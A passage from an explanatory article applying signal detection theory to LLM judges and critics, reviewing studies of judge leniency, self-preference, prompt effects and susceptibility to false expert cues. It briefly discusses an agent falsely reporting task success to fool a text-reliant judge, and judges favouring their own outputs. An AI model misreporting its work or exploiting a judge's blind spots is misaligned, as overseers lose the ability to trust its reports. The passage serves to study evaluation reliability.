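| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 2.6 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 8.2% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 2.6 | +0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 2.8 | +0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.2% | 19.1% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 2.0 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 3.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 2.3 | +0.68 |
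| Qwen3-VL-30B | 46.3% | 0.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 2.8 | +1.49 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F. Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, but the older Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 90.2%.

The most common mistake was accepting a run in which the agent hadn't finished the task. This made up two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Part of this imbalance comes from the mix of runs. When 57% of runs are failures, a judge that is equally accurate on failed and successful runs would still make about 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. The leniency share, which is the share of a critic's mistakes that are acceptances of wrong answers, also depends partly on the mix of right and wrong answers.

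Sun and colleagues think the judges trust the agent's own account too much. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw affected only 5–7%, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. If judges rely heavily on the text, an agent that wrongly reports success could easily fool them. But accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text, so the agent's account must have helped the judges more often than it misled them.

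The researchers also made a set of 284 especially hard runs, mostly ones that the annotators had disagreed about. Opus 4.8 did best, with an accuracy of 69.7%. A judge that failed every run would have been about as accurate, since 70% of the runs were failures, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 50%. Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of the failures and accepted about 70% of the successes, so its balanced accuracy was also 69.7%.

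### What a single score hides

It is inconvenient to compare critics by two numbers, because one critic often has the better hit rate and the other the better false-alarm rate. People therefore tend to choose a single score. These are the usual candidates for critics A and B:

| Score | A, 20% wrong | B, 20% wrong | A, 50% wrong | B, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 86% | 80% | 80% |
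| F1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Accuracy depends on how many of the claims are wrong, and it doesn't show which kind of mistake a critic makes. On the hard OSReward runs, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 59.2%, ten points below Opus 4.8's, but its balanced accuracy was less than two points lower and its d′ was slightly higher. Its accuracy was lower because it was lenient and many of the runs were failures.

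Accuracy can also fall only because a critic has become stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check whether restaurant recommendations met a customer's requirements. When each recommendation came with a detailed account of how an assistant had supposedly checked it, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models still caught nearly every bad recommendation. The entire drop came from false alarms, which rose from 39% to 60%.

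F1 combines precision and hit rate:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 doesn't count the sound claims that a critic correctly accepts. It also changes with the share of claims that are wrong. B has a higher F1 than A when 20% of claims are wrong, but a lower one when half are. A critic that disputed every claim would score 0.33 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the error rate, provided the errors are equally hard to spot. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a judge that will compare other models. Their argument follows from the dispute-rate formula, D = F + e(H − F). If one writing model's error rate is ten points higher than another's, the critic's dispute rate is 10(H − F) points higher. That difference would be six points for critics A and B, and zero for C. H − F is called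 Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2.

In one example, 83 of 1,000 answers violated a policy. A strict judge caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while a lenient judge caught 47 and raised 69. The lenient judge had better accuracy, precision and F1, but the strict judge had higher balanced accuracy, at 81% against 75%. The strict judge was also more skilled as measured by d′, at about 1.8 against 1.6. Most of the six-point gap in balanced accuracy came from the judges' thresholds, though. If both judges had a c of 0, the gap would shrink to about two points.

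Another example from Collot and colleagues is less convincing. Out of 200 violations in 1,000 answers, one judge caught 50 with 20 false alarms, and the other caught 40 with none. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better because its balanced accuracy was 61%, against 60% for the second. But if a dispute leads to deletion, the second judge might well be preferable, since it raised no false alarms. The first judge isn't clearly better at comparing models either. If two models' violation rates differed by ten points, the rates measured by the first judge would differ by 2.25 points and those measured by the second by 2. But the first judge's false alarms add noise, and with a violation rate around 20%, the second judge would detect the difference slightly more reliably from the same number of samples.

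Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking other models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 62% for the judge with the highest F1. The simulated judges had random hit and false-alarm rates, so many were worse than guessing. The advantage of balanced accuracy might be different among judges that people would consider using.

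Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which way a critic errs. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a different task, deciding whether to call a software tool. Two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time. An extreme threshold can lower balanced accuracy even when skill stays the same. Moving A's threshold down to c = −1 would lower its balanced accuracy from 80% to 72%.

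d′ is designed to exclude the threshold, so a poor judge can have an excellent d′. Qwen3-VL-30B missed more than half of the failed runs, yet it had a higher d′ than Opus 4.8. A developer who chose judges by d′ alone might pick it and then let most failures through. The safest practice is to publish H and F, along with the numbers of wrong and correct items used to calculate them. Readers can then calculate every score in this comparison for any error rate.

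### When d′ misleads

Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged only if apparent fault follows bell curves of equal width in the two groups. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, yes-or-no verdicts can't test this. They give one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which together make a single point on the ROC plot, and ROC curves of many shapes can pass through that point.

Graded verdicts give several points, one for each place where the scale can be cut. Plotting z(H) against z(F) for each cut gives a straight line with a slope of 1 if the correct-claim and wrong-claim curves are bell curves of equal width. If their widths differ, the slope is the width of the correct-claim curve divided by the width of the wrong-claim curve.

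Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption of equal widths on three small language models answering factual questions. He used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence, and measured how well it separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52. Right answers were the "signal", so the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. These models weren't checking other models' claims, so the result doesn't show which curve would be wider for a critic, but it suggests that equal widths are a poor default.

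When the two curves have unequal widths, d′ can change substantially with the threshold. Suppose the wrong-claim curve is 1.67 times as wide as the correct-claim curve, which gives a slope of 0.6, and its peak is two of the narrower curve's standard deviations to the right. At a low threshold, this critic might have a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, for a d′ of 1.4. At a higher threshold, its rates would be 50% and 2.3%, for a d′ of 2.0. The critic would seem more skilled, although it had only become more lenient. A similar effect may explain the high d′ of the lenient OSReward judges, since some failed runs are obvious and others look just like successes, but this is a guess.

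When a rate is close to 0% or 100%, a few cases can change d′ a lot. Qwen3-VL-30B's false-alarm rate of 0.2% on 440 successful runs comes from one mistake. With five mistakes, its d′ would have been about 2.2 instead of 2.8. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of wrong and correct claims, but the result then depends on the size of the test. A critic that caught 20 out of 20 errors would get a z(H) of 1.98, and one that caught 200 out of 200 would get 2.81.

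Chen and colleagues report that d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7 in the restaurant experiment while the threshold moved, but the errors were too easy to show whether the models' skill had changed. The models missed only about four of 285 bad recommendations without an account of the checking, and none with a detailed one. That small drop in misses was enough to raise d′ slightly even though false alarms increased.

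Critics that search for evidence fit the theory less well, because such a critic may either find a page that refutes the claim or find nothing. A critic that found a refutation for 60% of wrong claims and for no correct ones would have a hit rate of 60% and no false alarms. If told to be stricter, it could only dispute some of the remaining claims at random. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, its hit rate would be 64% and its d′ about 1.6. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, its hit rate would be 80% and its d′ about 0.8, although its search was just as good. A critic told to be stricter might also search for longer, which would change its evidence as well as its threshold.

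Dong and colleagues point out another weakness of c, which is that it depends on the examples in the test. A critic whose threshold is one standard deviation above the peak for correct claims has a false-alarm rate of 16%. If blatant errors peak at three standard deviations, the critic would catch 98% of them and have a c of −0.5. If subtle errors peak at one, it would catch 50% and have a c of +0.5. The critic would look strict on the blatant errors and lenient on the subtle ones, even though its threshold was the same. It is therefore safest to compare c between critics that checked the same claims.

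Dong and colleagues got round this by building questions with a fixed scale. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3, and the answer should be "Yes" above zero. A model's threshold is the score at which it starts to answer "Yes" more often than "No", measured on the same scale for every model. But the 44 models they tested responded mainly to whether a tool would help and hardly at all to how much, so the researchers trust only the sign and order of the thresholds. A similar test for critics could use dates that are wrong by one year, ten years or a hundred, but putting a wrong date and a missing caveat on the same scale would be much harder.

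## How strictness differs between model families

Models that are about equally accurate can make opposite kinds of mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade the same 600 answers, and the models were right 96.5% of the time on average. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always erred by accepting a wrong answer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra more often erred by rejecting a correct one.

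### Ten models grade 600 answers

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many academic fields. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions and any that needed an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the rest. Each grader saw the question, Gemini's answer and the verified reference answer, and marked Gemini's answer correct or incorrect.

Every model graded the answers with three prompts. One was a bare instruction, one added some guidance and four examples, and the longest had detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each model used each prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before giving a verdict. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort graded all 600 answers.

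The graders' majority verdict became the label for the 429 answers on which all 60 agreed and for another 124 on which at least 54 agreed. The researchers labeled the remaining 47 ambiguous answers by hand. Using the graders' own verdicts as labels inflates the 96.5% average accuracy, because no grader could be marked wrong on the 429 unanimous answers, even if all 60 had made the same mistake. On the other 171, average accuracy was 88%.

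Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured strictness by the leniency share, the share of mistakes that are wrong acceptances. These results combine all of each model's prompts and effort levels. The counts are calculated from the published shares and totals.

| Model | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Leniency share | Leniency share on near-agreement answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 208 | 6 | 97% | 100% of 27 mistakes |
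| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 16 | 87% | 73% of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 105 | 28 | 79% | 24% of 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 71 | 21 | 77% | 25% of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 33 | 69% | 0% of 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 66 | 39 | 63% | 14% of 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 55 | 59% | 55% of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 72 | 44% | 15% of 52 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 32 | 42 | 43% | 0% of 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 93 | 41% | 0% of 57 |

(GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese developers, and gpt-oss is an OpenAI model that anyone can download.)

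The last column covers the 124 answers on which nearly all graders agreed. The leniency share there runs from 0% for the three OpenAI models to 100% for Gemini, but some of these figures rest on very few mistakes. GPT-5.5 made only five, all with the longest prompt. A model with a true leniency share of 40% would still make five strict mistakes in a row about 8% of the time. Terra's 57 mistakes are stronger evidence, although it may have misjudged some of the same answers under more than one of its six combinations of prompt and effort. It made 41 of the 57 with the longest prompt, which it used at only two effort levels, so it misjudged at least 21 different answers.

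The study also counts any disagreement with the majority on these 124 answers as a mistake. If Gemini correctly accepted an answer that the other nine models wrongly rejected, the study would count Gemini as lenient.

### What the leniency share leaves out

The leniency share, L, depends on the error rate e as well as on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

L = e(1 − H) / [e(1 − H) + (1 − e)F]

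A critic that catches 70% of wrong claims and disputes 10% of correct ones has a leniency share of 43% if 20% of the claims are wrong, 75% if half are wrong, and 92% if 80% are wrong. The share rises, even though the critic is the same, because there are more wrong claims for it to miss and fewer correct ones for it to dispute.

A critic that is equally reliable on wrong and correct claims has a leniency share equal to e, the share of claims that are wrong, so 50% is neutral only when half the claims are wrong. In the study, 47 ambiguous answers produced 1,004 of the 1,267 mistakes. Gemini's six combinations wrongly accepted answers in this group 181 times. Each wrong answer can be accepted at most six times, so at least 31 of the 47 must have been wrong, and an equally reliable critic would have a leniency share of at least 66% on the whole group. Terra's share was 64% and Claude Haiku 4.5's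 was 60%, so both were slightly strict on these answers even though most of their mistakes were acceptances.

The mix of answers can't explain the differences between models, though, because all the models graded the same answers. Gemini made about 35 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, which is about fifty times Terra's ratio of 0.7.

The leniency share also doesn't measure how many mistakes a model makes. gpt-oss and Terra have almost the same share, but Terra made more than twice as many mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks stricter than GPT-5.5, with a share of 59% against 69%, but it accepted slightly more wrong answers. Its share is lower only because it rejected more correct answers.

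The leniency share can be misleading because it also falls when models wrongly reject more answers. It was 81.3% with the bare instruction, 73.3% with the middle prompt and 52.4% with the longest. From the bare instruction to the longest prompt, wrong acceptances fell by a quarter, from 330 to 249, but wrong rejections tripled, from 76 to 226, and accuracy slipped from 96.6% to 96.0%. Terra wrongly accepted answers 22 times with either prompt, but its leniency share fell from 71% to 28% because its wrong rejections rose from 9 to 56.

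Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. Under the longest prompt, graders also had to check the reasoning and fail any answer that contained a critical error, even if its final result looked plausible. A grader that followed this rule could reject an answer that graders would pass under the other two prompts, and the rejection would then count as a mistake when compared with the majority label.

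Reasoning effort made little difference on average. The leniency share was 69.2% at the default setting and 66.9% at the low one, with nearly the same accuracy. Individual models changed more. At the low setting, Qwen's share fell from 78% to 50%, while DeepSeek's rose from 39% to 51%. Each of these four figures is based on only 49 to 70 mistakes, so some of the change may be due to chance.

All of these models were given the reference answer, so their task was easier than that of a critic that must work out whether a claim is wrong without one. Their disagreements were probably about how closely an answer had to match the reference and whether flawed reasoning mattered. A model that is lenient on those points may not be lenient about an unsupported factual claim.

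### Separating self-preference from leniency

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only grader from the same developer as the model that wrote the answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest this might help explain its leniency. Self-preference is a critic's tendency to judge its own or its family's outputs more favorably than their quality warrants. Because one model wrote all the answers, it is impossible to tell whether Gemini showed self-preference or is lenient with every model's answers.

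The solution is to have several critics check several authors, and to compare how often each critic accepts wrong answers from each author. Suppose models P, Q and R all check wrong answers by P and by Q:

| Critic | Accepts P's wrong answers | Accepts Q's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 40% |
| Q | 30% | 20% |
| R | 35% | 25% |

P accepts its own wrong answers 20 points more often than Q's. Q and R also accept P's wrong answers 10 points more often than Q's, so P's errors are probably more convincing. The remaining 10 points are self-preference. R is needed to show this because, with only P and Q, those 10 points could equally mean that Q favours its own answers. P also accepts more of Q's errors than the other critics do, so it is more lenient in general.

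*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar control to pairwise judges, which choose the better of two answers. Earlier studies had measured self-preference by how often a judge picked its own answer when that answer was the worse one. But when a judge has answered a question wrongly, it often can't tell which answer is better, and if it guesses, it will pick its own half the time. One of these studies, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), compared each judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments of their quality. This corrects for a judge that rates its answers highly because they are good, but not for one that is guessing.

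To measure self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and left the competing answer unchanged. If the judge gave its own wrong answer a higher probability of winning than the substitute, they counted the difference as self-preference. They reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

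Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers on a reading test an average 33.5% chance of winning, but it gave other models' equally wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher, so the 33.5% figure isn't evidence of self-preference. Some self-preference did remain on open-ended requests, where Gemma 2 9B favoured its own answers by 22.9 points. In the Qwen2.5 family, the remaining preference rose from about zero for the smallest models to 11.9 points for the one with 32 billion parameters. These last figures are less certain, because three other models decided which answer was better, and two answers that both lose to a competitor aren't necessarily equally bad. Most of the judges are also several generations old.

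Pairwise comparisons can't show whether a judge is lenient in general, because the judge must pick a winner. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used ratings instead. It also removed differences in writing style, which might let a model recognise its own work, by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made each one. The models had recognisable tastes, since a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time.

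Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model in which each score depends on the judge's general severity, the quality of the selecting model's work, the particular selection, and whether the judge was rating its own selection. After they excluded two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

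When the researchers let self-preference differ between judges, it varied by about half a point, so some models may favour their own selections while others mark them down. General severity varied far more. Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' selections an average of 3.5, and Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.0.

In a second experiment, the prompt labelled each selection as "your own" or as coming from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Selections labelled "your own" scored about 0.4 points higher, regardless of who had made them, and all ten judges showed the effect. A critic may therefore be fair to an unlabelled answer but lenient towards one that the prompt attributes to it.

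### Checking within and across families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including maths, science, general knowledge, Sudoku and 3-SAT. Each critic marked answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. The main comparisons used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model checked its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

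The researchers measured how much a critic would help if a writing model kept trying until the critic accepted an answer. They call this the verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a writer gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a critic accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points over the writer's 60%. If the critic accepted 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain would be only 9 points.

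Gains from checking were largest when critics checked answers from other families, smaller within a family, and smallest when models checked their own answers. Models that were better at answering questions were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing by checking their own answers, which may be because they already do this while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

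How strictly a critic judges another model may depend less on whether they share a developer than on how similarly they reason. Lu and colleagues used a text-comparison model to measure the similarity of models' solutions, and found that critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This held both within and between families. The families in this study also overlap, because the DeepSeek models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further.

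This pattern isn't necessarily self-preference. A strong model mainly gets the hardest questions wrong, so its own wrong answers are hard to catch. When it checks other families, it also sees weaker models' mistakes on easier questions. Unlike Roytburg and colleagues, Lu and colleagues didn't compare equally wrong answers to the same question, so question difficulty could explain part of the difference. A critic may also repeat its original mistake when it checks its own answer, without favouring its own work.

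People building a checking system usually already have a writing model and need to choose a critic for it. The averages from Lu and colleagues reflect a slightly different comparison, because they keep the critic the same and change the writer. GitHub's test, in which code reviewers from mixed families caught more critical bugs, is closer to the actual choice. Both results favour a critic from another family, but neither suggests that having a different developer makes a bad critic good.

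### Models as paper reviewers

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human peer reviewers. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers submitted to two major AI conferences, NeurIPS in 2022 and ICLR in 2023 and 2025, and rated each paper out of 10. The researchers then subtracted the human reviewers' average rating of each paper from each model's rating.

Most models gave higher ratings than people did. The gap was clearest for Llama 3.3 70B, whose ratings were 1.5 points higher at ICLR 2023, 1.8 higher at ICLR 2025 and 2.4 higher at NeurIPS. GPT-5.4's ratings were about half a point lower than people's at both ICLR conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini's were lower at all three conferences.

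These gaps depend on which papers the models read. The models mainly overrated weak papers, and the researchers had balanced their sample across decisions, so it contained a larger share of accepted papers than submissions usually do. If people give rejected papers 4 and accepted papers 7, while a model gives everything 6.5, the model looks a point too generous on an even mix but half a point too harsh on accepted papers alone. On a typical set of submissions, where most papers are rejected, Llama would probably look even more generous than it did here.

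A single rating also doesn't show what a reviewer is strict about. The models usually complained less than the human reviewers about unclear writing, and often complained more about missing details needed to reproduce the work. The share of criticism about clarity was 20 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini than for the human reviewers. The ratings gap also varied by research field and tended to be larger for papers on machine learning systems than on neuroscience.

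Human ratings aren't ground truth, so GPT-5.4 may be too harsh or the human reviewers may be too lenient. The comparison shows only that GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B would rate the same ICLR papers about two points apart.

### Putting critics on one scale

Examination boards have long dealt with a version of this problem, because some examiners mark more harshly than others and each sees different candidates. A common solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the examiners' severity and the candidates' ability together. It can be adapted to language models acting as critics.

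In the simplest version, each claim has an apparent fault f and each critic has a severity s. If P is the probability that the critic disputes the claim, then

log[P / (1 − P)] = f + s

The left side is the log-odds of a dispute. It is 0 when P is 50%, about 1 when P is 73%, and about −1 when P is 27%.

Suppose critics X and Y check separate batches of claims and each disputes half of its batch, but the batches may differ. A third critic, Z, checks both and disputes 73% of X's batch and 27% of Y's. For simplicity, assume that all the claims within a batch have the same apparent fault.

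If Z's severity is set at 0, X's batch has a fault of 1 and Y's has a fault of −1. X's log-odds were 0 on a batch with a fault of 1, so its severity is −1. Y's log-odds were 0 on a batch with a fault of −1, so its severity is +1. Y is the stricter critic by two units. The model can also predict what would happen if they swapped batches:

| | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's batch | 50% | 73% | 88% (predicted) |
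| Y's batch | 12% (predicted) | 27% | 50% |

Without Z or other claims that the critics all judged, we couldn't tell whether a critic was strict or had received a bad batch of claims.

A "facet" is anything else that might affect the verdict, such as the author or the prompt, and each facet has its own term in the equation. Self-preference would appear as an extra term for a particular pairing of critic and author. For instance, if X had written Y's batch and disputed 5% of it rather than the predicted 12%, X might be favouring its own work. Chae and colleagues use a statistical model with much the same structure, except that it treats ratings as ordinary numbers.

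Severity on this scale still reflects a critic's skill at finding errors as well as its threshold for disputing claims. Suppose half of all claims are wrong, and two critics each dispute 10% of the correct ones. One catches 90% of the wrong claims and so disputes 50% of all claims, while the other catches 60% and disputes 35%. The first critic would get a higher severity estimate, although it raises no more false alarms and is just better at finding errors. If researchers know which claims are wrong, they can avoid this problem by estimating severity separately for wrong and correct claims.

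The Rasch model also assumes that all critics respond equally strongly to apparent fault. A critic that ignored the claims and disputed half of them at random would get the same middling severity as a balanced judge. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 came close to this in the story experiment, where at least 81% of their ratings for each quality fell on two neighbouring scores.

### Is strictness a family trait?

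Individual models differ widely in strictness, but their family explains little of the difference. The ten models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested include three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, which makes four pairs with the same developer. The leniency shares within these pairs differ by 19 points on average, compared with 23 points for all 45 possible pairs. Two of the OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, are 28 points apart. Four pairs aren't many, but if families had a characteristic strictness, models from the same developer should be much closer together.

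The tests of computer-use judges by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat strict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly lenient, and Claude Opus 4.8 was close to neutral. Haiku was also stricter than Sonnet 5 on the exam answers, so an individual model's strictness may partly carry over from one task to another.

Other comparisons between tasks are less consistent. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted almost every wrong exam answer it misjudged, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected outright more of the public's claims than the other systems in the Lenz study. GPT-5.4 was harsher than human reviewers, yet GPT-5.5 was the third most generous of the ten judges in the story experiment. Both the model versions and the tasks differ, so it isn't clear which difference matters more.

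Vaugrante and Hagendorff found more consistency between two similar tasks. The same ten models rated about 500 sentences for positivity and about 500 for toxicity. Models that tended to rate higher than people did on one task generally did so on the other. But changing the numerical scale could move a model's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points out of 7, while switching models changed the average by at most 0.53. GLM-5.3 agreed with people most closely in four of the twelve toxicity set-ups and ranked ninth in two others.

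Newer or larger versions don't change predictably either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured accuracy rather than strictness, but its results make it risky to assume that a new version will behave like the last. Moving from the smallest to the largest of four Qwen3 judges raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one set of comparisons and lowered it from 78% to 77% on another. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the pairwise tests. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that a larger Qwen model checked its own answers more reliably than a smaller one and depended less on the prompt's wording, but this pattern didn't carry over evenly to other families.

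Changing the prompt also affects some models more than others. On the exam answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency share fell from 83% with the bare instruction to 29% with the longest prompt, while Claude Sonnet 5's went from 74% to 75%. Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at about 97% with every prompt, so its leniency is the best candidate for a stable trait, but the evidence comes from one set of answers, written by a model from the same developer.

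A team that replaced GPT-5.5 with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra could therefore see wrong acceptances fall or rise, depending on its prompt. With the bare instruction, wrong acceptances would fall from 31 to 22 in 1,200 verdicts, and wrong rejections would rise from 7 to 9. With the longest prompt, wrong acceptances would rise from 18 to 22, and wrong rejections from 18 to 56.

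## How instructions, context and training change strictness

The same model can be fairly lenient in one setting and extremely strict in another. In *ChartJudgeBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models check charts that other models had drawn by writing code. One version of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B rejected 67% of flawed copies of a chart and 21% of faithful ones. When the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning, it rejected 99% of the flawed copies and 96% of the faithful ones.

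If a rejection counts as a dispute, the model's threshold c dropped from +0.2 to −2.1. Its detection skill d′ seems to have dropped too, from 1.2 to about 0.7, though hit and false-alarm rates this close to 100% make d′ unreliable. Instructions, remarks in the prompt and further training can also move a critic's threshold. To tell whether skill changed too, researchers need both rates from before and after the change.

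### Asking for errors

"Find the errors in this answer" implies that the answer has errors, while "Assess this answer" doesn't. A critic that took the first prompt literally would find fault with every answer, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100%. Real critics probably react less strongly, but a prompt that presupposes errors should still lower their threshold for reporting one.

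In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton gave a judge a harsh persona. Four models had explained how they classified a sample of 400 texts as positive, neutral or negative, and GPT-OSS 120B scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. The first prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, and the second added three lines telling the judge to be harsh but fair. With the harsh prompt, each model's average score fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points.

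The harsh scores were also more spread out, and Overton interprets this as the judge making finer distinctions. But random scores would be spread out too, and nobody had established which explanations were good. The published averages allow a rough check because Overton included Command A as the best model on the classification task and Gemma 3 as a weak one. The harsh prompt widened the gap between them only from 0.02 to 0.04 points. It also moved GPT-OSS's own explanations from near the top to last place, behind Gemma's, mostly because their coherence score fell from 4.86 to 3.63. These averages aren't strong evidence, since a model can classify well and explain badly, but they give no reason to think the judge became more skilled.

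Giving a model a strict persona doesn't guarantee strict verdicts. Wu and colleagues told every model that it was a strict quality checker, but Gemini 3 Pro still accepted 36% of flawed chart edits, and Kimi-VL accepted 97%. Detailed rules may have more effect than a persona, since the longest prompt Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested tripled wrong rejections.

### Four worked examples

Wu and colleagues also tested whether examples could make judges less lenient. Each judge saw a chart, an instruction for changing it, and the result. It had to accept the edit only if the change was right and nothing else had been damaged. Of the 335 edits, 172 were flawed.

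With four worked examples in the prompt, four of the five judges caught more flawed edits. The researchers treat "accept" as the positive verdict, so what they call specificity is the hit rate. They report it with and without examples, but they report false alarms only without them. The last column of this table is calculated, and gives the false-alarm rate that each judge would have with examples if its d′ had stayed the same:

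| Judge | Hit rate, no examples | False-alarm rate, no examples | Hit rate, four examples | False-alarm rate if skill is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0% | 4.9% | 84.3% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 9.3% | 82.5% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.6% | 16.0% | 58.1% | 18% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 27.9% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 19% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 32.6% | 22.7% | 32.0% | 22% |

The rise in Gemini's hit rate after it saw the examples doesn't show whether its skill improved. Its skill improved if it wrongly rejected fewer than 16% of good edits, and got worse if it wrongly rejected more. Accuracy wouldn't show this either, because Gemini had been too lenient for a set in which half the edits were flawed, and a lower threshold for rejecting edits would alone have raised its accuracy from 79% to 84%.

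The gains for Qwen and InternVL amount to six or seven edits each, so they may be due to chance. The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.2 are much larger.

Examples could plausibly affect both a judge's skill and its threshold. In one case, Gemini accepted an edit that moved a chart's legend to the top left as requested, although the legend now covered a bar and its labels. Seeing an example like this might make a judge more skilled by teaching it to look for other side effects. But if most examples ended in rejection, the judge might simply learn to reject more often. Researchers could separate these effects by varying the share of rejected examples and measuring both rates each time.

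### A false report from an expert

A critic's prompt often includes someone else's opinion, such as a reviewer's note or the verdict of a cheaper model that screened the work first. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false opinion could mislead judges that could check the facts themselves. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They read the record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Depending on the task, they could run code, query databases or search the web before deciding. Automatic checks supplied the ground truth.

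Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the majority result counted as its verdict. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt and repeated the process. If the judge had passed the work, the sentence claimed that a domain expert had confidently found some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the work, it claimed that the expert had found every requirement met.

The main measure was the harmful flip rate:

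harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong / all verdicts that were correct without the cue

Opus 4.7 was right about 747 items without the cue, and 287 of those verdicts became wrong, so its harmful flip rate was 38%. The helpful flip rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the cue corrected. These rates combine all five datasets and are calculated from the published counts:

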